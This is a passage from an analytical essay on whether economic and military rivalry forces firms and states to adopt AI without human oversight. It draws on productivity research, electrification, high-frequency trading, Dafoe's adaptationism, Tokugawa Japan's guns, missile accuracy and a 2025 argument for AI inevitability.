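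The gap in output per employee is even wider. Bloom and Van Reenen's *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?* cites a fourfold difference from the same research, and differences in capital and other inputs account for only half of it.

A ratio of 1.92 means that the weaker plant uses 92% more inputs for each unit it makes. If human oversight of an AI system added 5% to a plant's costs, that would be a small handicap by comparison. But statisticians often measure output by its sales value, so some apparently productive plants may just charge higher prices. And one of the least productive plants may be unable to absorb another 5% in costs.

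Syverson (2004) asked why efficient plants do not undercut the others until all the remaining plants are equally productive. His explanation is that customers cannot always switch easily. A builder cannot order wet concrete from a cheaper plant 300 miles away, because it would set on the road, so a high-cost local plant can stay open. He found that productivity varied less in industries where buyers could easily substitute one producer's goods for another's. A firm that holds back is therefore at greater risk in these industries than in those where customers would find it hard to switch.

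Badly managed firms also survive. Bloom and Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007) covers 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Interviewers telephoned plant managers, asked how they tracked production, set targets and promoted people, and scored the answers without telling the managers they were being scored. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, but a long tail of extremely badly managed firms was still in business.

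Bloom and Van Reenen found more poor management where competition was weak and in family firms that handed control to the eldest son. Together, these two conditions accounted for about half of the badly managed firms in the tail. The result partly supports Friedman, since stronger competition was associated with better management. In later work, quoted in Econlib's *Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen write*, they say that competition both removes the worst firms and pushes the rest to improve. It does so unevenly. The United States has relatively few very badly managed firms, while Brazil and India have many.

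Some of the variation lies inside firms, where competition does less to remove it. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) used a survey of 32,000 American manufacturing plants, conducted with the Census Bureau, and found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. A company that knows how to run a plant well may still run another badly for years, because the good plant's profits keep both open.

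Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute about 20% of the spread in productivity to management, twice as much as to information technology. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen put management's share at about 30%. On either estimate, a well-run firm that is slow to buy new software could easily outperform a badly run firm that buys it early.

### Forty years of electric motors

Firms can hold out against even a very useful technology for a long time. The economist Paul David described the electrification of factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until around 1920.

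In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the rest, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Buildings no longer needed heavy frames to hold up the shafting, so companies could build lighter, single-story factories.

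An owner usually had to build a new factory to get the gains from electric motors, and many owners had old factories that still worked. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. Most factories had not switched by 1900, so a typical holdout had many years to change. David's figures do not show how many holdouts went out of business before switching.

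The delay also makes early results easy to misread. A survey of electrified factories in 1905 would have found modest savings, but an owner who concluded from this that electricity hardly mattered would have been wrong.

### Copying for the sake of appearances

A technology can also spread quickly when competition is weak. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become similar. They argued that an organisation needs legitimacy as well as efficiency, because banks, customers, regulators and prospective employees all have ideas about what a proper organisation looks like. The first adopters of a practice may want to improve performance. Once enough others follow, the practice becomes a sign of competence, and organisations adopt it whether or not it helps them.

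DiMaggio and Powell described how organisations come to adopt similar practices. A government or a large customer may insist on a practice. Managers who do not know what works may imitate an organisation that seems successful. People with the same professional training tend to bring the same ideas wherever they work.

One of their examples is a public television station that reorganised itself into divisions on the advice of consultants. Its executives doubted that the new structure, which duplicated some services, was more efficient. They adopted it because they thought it would impress the companies the station dealt with.

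The paper offers mostly hypotheses and illustrations, and it doesn't measure how much copying comes from a wish for legitimacy. Alchian had already explained imitation as a sensible choice by managers who cannot work out the best policy and so copy firms that have done well. Both accounts often fit the same case. A company that buys an AI system because its competitors have one might be learning from them or might want something to show its investors.

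The consequences for a holdout depend on why other firms adopted. If adopters have lower costs, they can take its customers. If they adopted mainly for appearances, the holdout may lose a loan or a contract because it seems old-fashioned. That can do serious harm, but the firm can respond with a better explanation or a token purchase. Copying for appearances, like the wish to control workers, makes rapid adoption weaker evidence for step 1. It weakens step 2 less, since lenders and customers can punish a firm for looking out of date even when its methods are sound.

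### Trading against machines

Automated trading is much closer to the world Friedman described. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, so their prices should move together. When one price moves before the other, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one for an almost certain profit. This is called arbitrage, and the first trader to act gets the profit.

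Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured these opportunities in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit from each one stayed about the same. A system that needed 50 milliseconds to respond could have caught more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011.

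Firms spent heavily to keep up. One company laid a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York, for about $300 million, to cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. A person takes around 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so no human trader could compete for these trades.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who co-edited the collection on the social shaping of technology, gives the fullest account of this change in *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021). He interviewed traders, engineers and exchange staff, and describes systems that respond to a price change in less than 100 billionths of a second. At that speed, the position of a microwave tower or the length of a cable inside a building affects how much a firm earns, and firms compete over both.

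Speed alone did not bring about the change to electronic trading. Chicago's futures exchanges belonged to their members, many of whom made a living by shouting and signalling in trading pits. MacKenzie shows that these members resisted electronic trading for years. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange at first offered it mainly when the pits were closed.

The London exchange LIFFE lost a market by resisting electronic trading. It kept its pits while a competitor in Frankfurt, the DTB, traded the same German government bond futures on screens. American regulators allowed the DTB to install its terminals in the United States in 1996. LIFFE had most of the trade in these futures at the start of 1997 and almost none by the end of 1998, and it then switched to screens as well. An exchange is an extreme case because traders want to be where the other traders are, so once some began to leave, the rest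 had less reason to stay.

This is strong evidence for steps 1 and 2. Machines had a clear advantage, and traders who competed by hand for the same opportunities lost them. It is weaker evidence for step 3, the claim that no supervised arrangement competes as well. People cannot review each trade, but they still write the programs, limit how much a program may buy or lose, and switch it off. These powers matter. In August 2012 a faulty software update at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes before its staff stopped the system. Knight had to find a rescuer within days, and another firm later took it over.

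American regulators had already required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the market, and they fined Knight $12 million because its checks were inadequate. Every broker must pay for such checks, so having them does not put a careful firm at a disadvantage. Regulation therefore helped to keep some control over trading systems even as competition removed people from individual trades.

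Most investors do not compete on speed. A pension fund that buys shares to hold for twenty years gains almost nothing from trading a millisecond faster, although it may pay slightly more for its shares because of the firms that do compete this way. High-speed trading was so strictly competitive because speed decided thousands of contests a day, the winner of each took the entire gain, and trading partners did not care which firm they traded with. Few bakeries or law firms compete under similar conditions.

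### Changing the race

A tiny advantage in speed is valuable largely because most exchanges have a rule that orders are processed one at a time, in order of arrival. A trader who is a millionth of a second ahead therefore gets the whole trade. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed that this rule produces a race even among equally fast firms.

Suppose ten such firms follow a share, and one of them has publicly offered to sell it at $100. News then raises its value to $101. The seller rushes to cancel the offer while the other nine rush to accept it. Each firm's message is equally likely to arrive first, so the seller loses a dollar a share nine times out of ten. Firms that post offers protect themselves by asking for slightly higher prices, which ordinary investors pay.

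Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges instead collect orders and hold an auction at short intervals, such as every 100 milliseconds. All the orders in a batch would trade at a single price. Traders who spotted the same opportunity would then have to outbid one another, which would pass most of the profit to the other side of the trade. If one firm is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another, its extra speed would matter only when news arrives in a particular 0.1-millisecond window before an auction, which happens about one time in a thousand.

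The existing rule costs investors a substantial amount. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts to trade that ordinary trading data leave out. They found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms took part in most of them. The researchers estimated that ending these races would make trading about 17% cheaper for investors.

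Some exchanges have changed their rules. The American exchange IEX passes incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During the delay, IEX updates the prices of certain waiting orders, so a fast trader cannot trade against them at an old price. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. In 2020 it rejected another exchange's plan to delay orders from traders who accept posted offers but not from those who post them.

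Taiwan's stock exchange ran its main trading session as a series of batch auctions for many years, then moved to continuous trading in March 2020. Exchanges elsewhere have a financial reason to keep speed valuable, because they sell fast data and space for traders' computers next to their own.

These cases count against the strongest version of step 4, in which nobody can change the rules of competition in time. An exchange and its regulator can reduce the penalty for being slightly slow, even acting within one country. But none of the reforms brought people back into individual trades. A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to read the news and decide on a price. And by the time anyone proposed the auctions, the trading pits had already lost most of their business.

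### Are firms without AI losing ground?

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. If going without AI quickly put firms out of business, a huge number of the three-quarters that don't use it would have closed. But many of them may have little use for AI, so the figure is better evidence about the whole economy than about industries where AI is already very useful.

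AI has had a limited effect on profits so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, and this share had not grown. A company that gains nothing from AI has no extra money to expand or cut its prices.

But adopters' flat profits can hide pressure on holdouts. Suppose every firm in an industry sells a product for 100 and makes it for 90. AI then lowers the cost to 80 for the firms that use it, and competition among them lowers the price to 90. They still earn 10 per unit, so a manager could truthfully report that AI had not changed the firm's profit. A holdout whose costs are still 90 now earns nothing. Ruling this out would require data on prices and holdouts' profits, as well as adopters' reports.

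Software is a good place to look for competitive pressure because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Customers do not pay for coding activity. If a team uses AI to write far more code but its users download hardly any more software, a rival that works without AI has not yet lost much. The extra code may be waiting for people to test it, or few people may want the additional programs. The testing backlog would shrink if AI took over testing as well, and a firm that insisted on human review could then fall behind quickly.

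None of this evidence directly compares holdouts with adopters. A proper test would follow similar firms in the same industry for several years and record which lost customers or closed. It would also have to account for management quality, because well-run firms may adopt AI earlier and would probably have grown faster anyway. The Census and McKinsey figures also combine firms that delegate decisions to AI with firms that only use it as an aid.

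So there is no good evidence yet that firms without AI are generally falling behind, and even less that firms that supervise their AI are losing to firms that don't. This is only limited reassurance for firms that hold back. Electric motors also brought modest gains until factories reorganized around them, and AI systems improve much faster than motors did. If delegating to AI came to give firms in some industry a growth advantage of 50 points a year, they would double in size relative to their rivals in less than a year and a half, and figures from two years earlier would not show it.

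## When does rivalry override what a society wants?

Courts and regulators limit what one firm can do to another, but no higher government limits what states can do to each other. A state that falls behind its rivals can lose territory and independence as well as income. If competition ever forces people to adopt a technology they dislike, it is likely to happen through rivalry between states. The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how this could work in *On Technological Determinism*, a 2015 article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*.

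### Military–economic adaptationism

Dafoe started from a disagreement among scholars that seemed to depend on their methods. Scholars who study particular decisions closely, as SCOT researchers do, usually conclude that people shape technology, while those who compare whole civilisations over centuries usually conclude that technology takes a course nobody chose. He thought each group could be right about the scale it studied.

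Constructivists asked determinists how an abstraction like "technology" could make anyone do anything. Dafoe answers that the force comes from rivals. His theory, military–economic adaptationism, applies under three conditions.

1. Military or economic competition is intense and goes on for a long time.
2. New technology makes new ways of organising a society possible.
3. Some of these new arrangements give an advantage in the competition.

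When all three conditions hold, the advantageous arrangements spread whether or not people like them. Some societies lose land or trade to neighbours that have adopted them, and others copy those neighbours soon enough to avoid such losses.

The theory assumes something like step 1 of the rivalry argument, that the new arrangement brings an advantage, and explains why holdouts would then be punished (step 2). It doesn't establish step 3. If two arrangements work equally well and one of them keeps people in charge, competition leaves a society free to choose between them.

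If Dafoe is right, the features of technology that help in war and trade should improve over the centuries, even when most people gain nothing. In a February 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave the energy a civilisation can use and the speed of its transport as examples. Farming is another example. It spread even though the evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare declined after people took it up. Farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers because they could feed many more people from the same land.

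The theory also implies that persuading one country to give up a useful weapon may achieve nothing lasting if its rivals keep theirs. Reformers might achieve more by working for a treaty, or for anything else that makes the competition less severe.

Dafoe treats his theory as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which law, taste and belief can also select technologies. Constructivist accounts are another case. He therefore disagrees with constructivists less about whether people choose than about how long a choice can last once a rival has chosen differently.

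### Free choices and a fixed trend

Dafoe explained the difference in scale with an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers find that wind makes ripples, and others find that thrown stones do. Another researcher notices that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot explain how the Moon could move water. The others would be wrong to dismiss this, because they could never have discovered the tide by studying ripples.

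A simple model shows how choices that nobody can predict may produce a trend that anybody can. Suppose that many states decide freely whether to keep a standing army. In each generation, a share *c* of the states without one either raise one out of fear or lose their place to a state that has one. A share *m* of the states with an army disband it for reasons of their own. The proportion of states without an army then settles at

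m / (m + c).

If *m* is 5% and *c* is 20%, one state in five has no army in the long run. If *c* is only 1%, five in six have none. In either case, a historian could predict the overall proportion but not what any particular state would do. Rivalry overrides what societies want to the extent that *c* exceeds *m*.

This prediction is much less reliable when there are only a few competitors. If five states each had an independent 20% chance of having no army, the chance that at least one had none would be about 67%. An observer who knew only that states generally tend to have armies therefore couldn't reliably predict that all five would have one.

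Wars are rare, so *c* would be tiny if states changed only after losing one. Dafoe answers this with vicarious selection, in which people test a choice against a model of the world before trying it in reality. The psychologist Donald Campbell developed the idea, and the historian Walter Vincenti applied it to aircraft design. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones before building a full aeroplane. Governments similarly hold war games, study other countries' defeats and change their armies before anyone attacks.

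Vicarious selection makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. A minister who builds railways for fear of invasion behaves just like one who admires military greatness and talks about invasion to get the money, so a critic can always say that ideology, not competition, produced the decision. Dafoe acknowledged this problem in the interview.

The result also depends on how good the model is. Engineers can check a wind tunnel against real flights every week, whereas a general staff may wait forty years to learn whether its idea of the next war was correct. Until then, it bases its choices on forecasts written by people with their own interests.

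### Limits and safeguards

Dafoe argues that competition constrains a society's choices least when law and culture set the rules, and most when strangers who share no institutions fight each other.

Most states today fall between these extremes. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, plans its cities or housing with invasion in mind. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined greatly and that countries share more of a common culture than they did a century ago, but he added that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. If he is right, step 4, the claim that nobody can change the rules of competition in time, is less certain now than it would have been in 1700.

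A more basic weakness of selection stories is that a historian can fit one to any outcome. A heavily armed state's army can be explained as an advantage if the state wins a war, or as a burden that a fitter state would have avoided if it collapses. Military history is especially open to this reasoning. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can fall into deterministic explanations without noticing, because they seldom discuss determinism.

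Dafoe's main safeguard was to look for a society that had gone against what competition favoured and ask why it changed course. If it changed because everyone came to prefer the new technology, the case would not support his argument. He also warned that most cases are less clear, because societies copy countries they admire, often the rich and powerful ones. A researcher therefore has to distinguish changes made under threat from changes made for prestige. It also helps to decide what counts as an advantage before looking at who survived, since otherwise "the fittest survived" is true by definition.

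### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe's case was Japan under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government of 1603 to 1868. Japanese smiths had copied Portuguese matchlock guns in the 1540s, and armies used them in large numbers during the civil wars that followed. As Dafoe tells it, the shogunate then gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, so the country lost the technology. This choice lasted about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

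The best-known version of the story is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and that this proved technology can be controlled. A reviewer for Dartmouth Alumni Magazine enjoyed the book but doubted its conclusion, because the episode took place in a closed feudal country during a long peace (*A Giant Step Back*, 1979).

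Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have been refuting much of the story that Japan gave up guns since the 1980s. The Sword Hunt of 1588 ordered farmers to hand over guns along with other weapons, but officials mostly enforced it against swords, which marked a man's class. Villagers openly kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer.

| Place | Guns held by villagers | Comparison |
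|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain (major parts) | 1,630 in 1634 | 2,173 in 1641 |
| Matsumoto domain | More than 1,000 in 1687 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 436 in 1745, among 955 households | 586 in 1836 |
| Mibu domain | 158 authorised in 1863 | 80 that its lord had to keep for the shogunate, according to records from 1633 |

Estimates for the whole country range from 150,000 to 200,000 guns. But Perrin was right that gun-making shrank. The smiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year or fewer by 1700. The shogunate did license production and pay some gunsmiths a stipend even when they made nothing, but warriors also had much less use for guns in peacetime. In the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy quotes the historian Peter Lorge's judgement that Japan's gunpowder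 revolution was "rendered irrelevant by peace".

Perrin argued that Japan refused a useful weapon out of principle. In the historians' corrected account, Japan kept the weapon but had little reason to improve it, so its gunners still had matchlocks long after European armies had moved on to better firearms. The case then fits what Dafoe's theory predicts for a society without serious rivals, but it is no longer an example of a people who wanted to abandon a weapon and managed to do so.

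The shogunate also limited guns for a competitive reason. The Tokugawa had beaten the other great families in war and wanted to keep them weak. They made lords spend long periods in the capital, kept the lords' wives and heirs there as hostages, and restricted the weapons and fortifications that each domain could have. An arms race between rivals inside one country can therefore stop for a very long time, although in Japan it took a conquest, after which the winner could impose limits on the others.

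Japan could do this mainly because it was an island and no foreign power seriously tried to invade. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships, two of them powered by steam, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He came back the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty.

Some Japanese had begun to react earlier. China's defeat by Britain in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842, frightened officials who read about it in reports from Dutch and Chinese traders. In 1841 Takashima Shūhan, an official from Nagasaki, demonstrated Western gunnery near the capital, and the domain of Saga was casting iron cannon by the time Perry came. These are good examples of vicarious selection, since the Japanese were responding to another country's defeat. Villagers also began to treat their guns as weapons in the 1840s, but they did so because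 they feared masterless samurai and other armed men in the countryside.

After 1853 foreign and domestic rivalry reinforced each other. Western ships bombarded the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū in 1863 and 1864. Chōshū then bought thousands of modern rifles and in 1866 defeated a much larger army sent by the shogunate. In 1868 the two domains helped overthrow the shogunate and restore the emperor. The new Meiji government introduced conscription in 1873 and in 1876 forbade former samurai to wear swords in public. The samurai class thus lost its privileges under a government led by former samurai, and a samurai rebellion failed in 1877.

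This is strong evidence that military rivalry can overturn a way of life that powerful people want to keep, but weaker evidence that holdouts disappear. China lost several wars to foreign powers, including one to Japan in 1895, and had to give up territory and pay large indemnities, but it remained a state. A country can be punished with anything from a bad treaty to conquest, and step 2 requires only enough punishment to make governments give in. Until the 1850s, Japan was also slow to respond to Western technology and suffered little for it. Competition started to constrain its choices only after Western fleets could reach it in strength.

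### British electricity

Dafoe's other example comes from *Networks of Power* (1983), in which Thomas Hughes, the historian of technological momentum, compared how electricity supply grew in Germany, the United States and Britain. In 1913, Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. Engineers knew that larger, linked systems were cheaper to run, and one was already operating around Newcastle. But many town councils owned their power stations and wanted to keep them, and Parliament protected local control. Dafoe sees this local control as a way of living that suited British politics but cost the country more money.

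The First World War made the drawbacks of the arrangement much more serious. Munitions factories needed a great deal more power, and new generators were hard to get, so the government pressed neighbouring suppliers to connect their systems. Suppose two towns each need 10 megawatts and each keep a spare 5-megawatt generator for breakdowns. Together they have 30 megawatts of capacity. If they connect their systems and share one spare, they need only 25, and the other spare can supply a shell factory. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the arrangement lasted until the Second World War, but the linking began earlier.

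When the war ended, local interests recovered some of their influence. A bill of 1919 would have let new electricity commissioners force suppliers to reorganise, but the House of Lords took out the compulsory powers. Parliament did not set up a board to build a national grid until 1926, in peacetime and largely to make power cheaper. Even then, councils and companies kept selling electricity to their own customers until the government nationalised the industry in 1948.

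So the war pushed Britain in the direction Dafoe's theory predicts, and the push weakened when the danger passed. Commercial rivalry had worked much more slowly. Britain competed with Germany and the United States for decades before 1914 and still kept its costly patchwork. The eventual arrangement was also a compromise, with central control of the main lines and local control of sales. Rivalry made linking the stations more urgent but did not determine who would own them.

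### Two centuries of technology adoption

Single cases can be chosen because they fit a theory, but Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a related idea on twenty technologies in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. The technologies included railways, telephones, tractors and computers. They asked whether countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states. An even spread should mean more competition, because more states can challenge one another with some hope of success.

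They first calculated each state's share of the world's power resources, averaging its shares of total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *n* states hold shares π₁ to πₙ, the concentration of power is

√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

This score equals 0 when all states are equally strong and 1 when a single state has everything. Four states with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would score about 0.26, while shares of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% would give about 0.43. The actual score ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the two centuries.

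The outcome was the yearly growth in each technology per person, measured in units such as kilometres of railway line or number of telephones. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones did not appear to be falling behind. The main analysis has 82,567 observations, one per technology, country and year.

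Technology spread faster when power was less concentrated. In the main analysis, a fall of one standard deviation (about 0.04) in the concentration score goes with a rise in yearly growth from 4.26% to about 5.6% (coefficient −0.336). At the higher rate, a technology would grow about threefold over twenty years instead of 2.3-fold.

Milner and Solstad explain the link through domestic politics. Established firms often lobby against a new technology that threatens them, while consumers want it. A government weighs the two, but it also worries about being too weak in a dispute with another state. In their model, the government chooses the level of support *s*, between 0 and 1, that gives the highest value of

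3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s).

V is the value of being secure, and it counts three times because firms, consumers and the government all care about it. The other terms are what firms lose and consumers gain from the technology itself. The world's competitiveness, τ, rises when disputes become more likely or power becomes more evenly spread.

An example with invented numbers shows how rivalry and domestic interests combine. Suppose government support at level s provides security worth 3τ·s, where τ measures the foreign threat, while consumers gain 2s and firms lose 4s². The government's best choice is then s = (2 + 3τ)/8. Without rivals, τ is 0 and support is 0.25. If τ rises to 1, support rises to about 0.63, but it reaches only 0.31 if the firms' losses are twice as large. In this model, rivalry adds weight to one side of a domestic argument rather than simply overriding what a society wants,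 and strong opponents can still offset most of that weight.

Swedish railways illustrate the process. For more than 25 years, members of the Swedish parliament debated and rejected public funding for railways. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Private attempts to build lines in the 1840s failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to build main lines at public expense. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister, compared railways to fortifications. Planners laid the routes with defence in mind, and in the early 1870s almost 15% of government revenue went to railways. People had known for years that trains could carry troops, so the war made an old argument more persuasive.

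The statistics warrant some caution. World power has only one concentration score a year, so the tens of thousands of observations contain at most 188 separate measurements of the proposed cause. Anything else that changed in the same years could account for the result. The main analysis also explains only about 9% of the variation in growth.

When Milner and Solstad average all countries and technologies into a single figure for each year, concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation. However, *Online Appendix* reports that one alternative measure, the number of coalitions that could dominate the great powers, loses its effect once they take the spread of democracy into account. Leaving out communication technologies also reduces the main effect by more than a third, from 0.336 to 0.209.

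Another test in the appendix is consistent with the original result if one accepts that the effect of concentration takes years to build up. When the yearly analysis controls for the previous year's growth, the effect drops from 0.352 to 0.066, but this is only the immediate effect. Growth in one year carries over into the next at a rate of 0.809, so a lasting change in concentration would eventually have an effect of 0.066/(1 − 0.809), or about 0.35, almost exactly the original figure.

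The direction of causation is also uncertain, because technology makes states powerful. Milner and Solstad found that past changes in concentration help predict later adoption, while past adoption does not help predict concentration. This pattern, known as Granger causality, supports their account, but an earlier factor could have caused both. The link also remained when they left steel and energy, which depend directly on technology, out of the power scores.

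The size of the effect matters more to the rivalry argument than whether it exists. When power was one standard deviation more concentrated than average, technology still spread at about 2.9% a year, so countries adopted a good deal of it even when rivalry was weaker. The study supports the view that governments respond to foreign rivals. But because it measures how fast countries adopted technology, and not what happened to the slow ones, it can't show how severely rivals punish countries that don't adopt.

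### Who wanted accurate missiles?

Nuclear missiles ought to be a good case for Dafoe, because the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile, heavily armed and in competition for more than forty years. Missiles became much more accurate over that period. The first American submarine missiles, which entered service in 1960, typically missed by a mile or more, and those of 1990 by about a hundred metres. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie instead argued that this happened because particular organisations had wanted accuracy and had worked to get it.

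Accuracy matters much more for some targets than for others. Military analysts rate a warhead's power to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, by

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²,

in which Y is the explosive yield and CEP, the circular error probable, is the distance within which half the warheads land. Halving the miss distance multiplies K by four, and getting the same improvement from a bigger bomb would take eight times the yield. A city is miles across, however, so a large warhead that misses by half a mile destroys it anyway. A country that only wanted to threaten cities in revenge for an attack could have stopped improving accuracy fairly early.

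The US Navy took roughly that position at first. The office that built its Polaris missile intended it to deter by threatening cities, and did not want demands for more accuracy to delay it. The Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet forces, so it cared more about precision. The Navy's goals changed after long arguments inside the government, and its Trident II missile could threaten silos too.

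Engineers helped create the demand for the technology they supplied. Charles Stark Draper, who ran a laboratory at MIT, promoted inertial guidance, which calculates a missile's position from onboard measurements of acceleration, without any outside signal. The physicist George Gamow had argued that such navigation could not work, but in 1953 Draper's equipment guided a bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles without the pilot's help. Draper then persuaded officers that they could have far better guidance if they paid for it, and he trained many of the people who later made decisions about it.

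MacKenzie also compared missiles with airliners, which used inertial navigation too. Once the error had fallen to about one nautical mile per hour of flight, airlines had no use for greater accuracy and wanted equipment that was cheaper and broke down less often. Airliners therefore did not follow missiles toward greater accuracy, as they should have if that were the technology's natural direction.

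MacKenzie's evidence is good evidence against the idea that technology has a logic of its own. It is less decisive against Dafoe, who can point out that both superpowers ended up with accurate missiles and that neither would have paid for them without the other. Airlines were not under this military pressure. But MacKenzie's evidence does narrow what rivalry can explain. The Cold War made it very hard for either side to go without a nuclear deterrent, but for years it allowed the Navy and the Air Force to want quite different ones.

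The missiles also show a weakness in vicarious selection. The war they were built for never happened, so they were selected entirely on forecasts. Even the tests were open to dispute. Test flights went from California to the Marshall Islands, but in a war American missiles would have flown over the Arctic. Some critics argued in the 1980s that small differences in gravity or weather might make them miss on that route. Most guidance specialists were confident that they could correct for this, but when no battle can settle such a question, the outcome depends on which experts the government believes.

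### The open door

The historian Lynn White, whose account of the stirrup is the usual example of technological determinism, did not consider himself a determinist. He wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, uses this image to argue that determinism is a distraction. People decide whether to use a weapon and how to adapt it to their needs. Roland adds that other people opened the door, so historians should ask who they were and what they hoped to gain. Sometimes those who want to enter pay someone to open it, as armed forces do when they fund weapons research.

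Dafoe replies that the door metaphor leaves out the pressure from rivals. He told 80,000 Hours that technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Roland's own history of the chariot gives Dafoe some support. After chariots appeared in the Near East in the eighteenth century BCE, states from Egypt to Mesopotamia had to either adopt them or drop out of wars between states. At Kadesh in 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and the Hittites fought a largely indecisive battle with an estimated 5,000 chariots between them. Within about a century, chariots no longer dominated warfare in the region.

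Roland thinks the chariot's sudden end shows that its power was never inevitable. But some historians think infantry with iron weapons learned to beat chariots. If so, one military advantage replaced another, as Dafoe's theory would predict. If instead the cost of horses and chariots bankrupted the states that kept them, rivalry had driven those states into a choice that ruined them all. The evidence is too thin to decide between these explanations. On either account, states that had competed this way for centuries gained no lasting security from it.

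Roland accepts part of this. He writes that a system of soldiers, suppliers and researchers can become self-sustaining and lead people into situations they would not have chosen and that do not serve their interests. He attributes this to politics and money, while Dafoe attributes it to the rival state. These causes often act together. The Swedish railway builders, for example, needed both a foreign war and a finance minister who could use it.

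Roland is more convincing about the kind of technology that states adopt. Between the world wars, every major power thought it needed military aircraft. Britain and the United States, separated from their likely enemies by water, developed long-range bombers. The main continental powers concentrated on fighters to control the air above the battlefields on their borders. Rivalry made it very risky to have no air force, but each government could still choose one that suited its situation. Rivalry could likewise push armed forces to buy AI weapons but leave them free to keep a human veto.

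## Would the same technologies arrive anyway, and can they be refused?

Dafoe's theory is about what societies do once a technology exists. Some writers go further and hold that nobody can stop a useful technology from arriving, because whatever one country or company declines to invent, another soon will. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this argument about AI that replaces human workers entirely in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

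### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

The essay supports this with historical examples. Inventors working independently often invent the same thing at about the same time, and societies that had no contact with each other developed farming, cities and writing. Governments have also tried and failed to restrict technologies that had no good substitute. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to limit strong encryption in the 1990s, and the software spread over the internet within five years.

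In the last part of their argument, which is about AI, Barnett and colleagues conclude that machines that do whole jobs will eventually outcompete machines that help people do them. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no workers. In their view, the only real choice is whether to speed up this change.

Their argument joins two claims that could each be true without the other. The first, that inventions come in a fixed order, is technological determinism, much as Heilbroner held it. The second, that a country without AI will quickly fall far behind, is competitive determinism.

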